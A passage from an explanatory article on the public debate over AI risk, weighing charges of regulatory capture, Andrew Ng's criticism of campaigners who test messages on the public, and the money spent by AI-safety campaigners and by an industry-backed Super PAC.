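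The charge of regulatory capture also fits some texts better than others. The 2023 statement proposed no rules for a company to exploit, but it raised demand for rules and left others to write them, and large companies have the money to take part. The Pro-Human AI Declaration would impose criminal penalties on executives and bar AI companies from undue influence over regulation, which AI companies have little reason to seek. The statement on Anthropic makes the charge against a company whose leaders had signed the 2023 statement three years earlier.

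A company with a selfish motive can still be right about the danger, so the motive is a reason to demand evidence from people outside the company. With a specific bill, lawmakers can also ask who would bear the costs. The developers with the largest models might support a rule that makes every open-source project pay for a licence in order to hurt small competitors, but that is unlikely to be their motive for supporting a rule that applies only to themselves.

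### Do campaigners say whatever works?

Ng also objects to campaign groups that are "surveying the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI", though he respects people who sincerely fear extinction. He cites a large British study in which warnings of extinction largely failed, while messages about environmental damage and AI in warfare got a stronger response. He says that job losses and harm to children also move people to act. He expects a flood of such messages and compares them with oil companies' efforts to frighten the public about nuclear power, which he says led to more air pollution and millions of early deaths.

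Campaigners do run such tests, and staff at the Seismic Foundation, which endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, helped run one. But Scheufele's advice to start from what the audience values is reasonable as long as the concerns are true. People can also have several worries at once. Hendrycks listed bias and cyberattacks among the urgent risks of AI in 2023, before these tests. The Future of Life Institute has also done practical work on present harms, agreeing in March 2026 to help Florida train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companions.

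Ng's suspicion is justified when a group's policy has little to do with the harm in its advertisement. A group that runs films about children and chatbots should propose something that would protect those children. If it proposes only a ban on superintelligence, it has misled parents who donate about what their money will buy. Suspicion is also justified when a group makes claims that are false or have no source, such as the script's prediction that AI would eliminate three quarters of jobs.

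Ng suggests judging campaigners partly by whether their position is consistent, a fair test that should also apply to his own side. He writes that "our community beat it back" when warnings of extinction were spreading a couple of years earlier, which describes a campaign but doesn't establish which side had the better argument. He also asserts that the public's view of data centres' environmental impact is "far worse than the reality" without giving a figure readers could check.

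### Money on both sides

Campaigners against unregulated AI now have enough money for mass advertising. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute started a campaign called Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million. Hardin describes it as a way to take the debate out of Washington and Silicon Valley. By March the campaign was running in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

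Supporters of the AI industry have far more money. Leading the Future, a Super PAC that backs candidates who favour light regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That is more than twelve times the institute's maximum planned spending on Protect What's Human, though the two sums pay for different things. A Super PAC can directly threaten a politician's career, while an issue campaign has to persuade voters and then rely on them to tell their representatives.

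Neither kind of spending necessarily informs anyone. Advertisers pay for attention or votes, and a thirty-second television advertisement is too short to present the range of expert opinion. The month of events in a Dutch library was better suited to that, but it relied on staff who had other work, and several of the libraries were unsure whether to continue after the tour ended.
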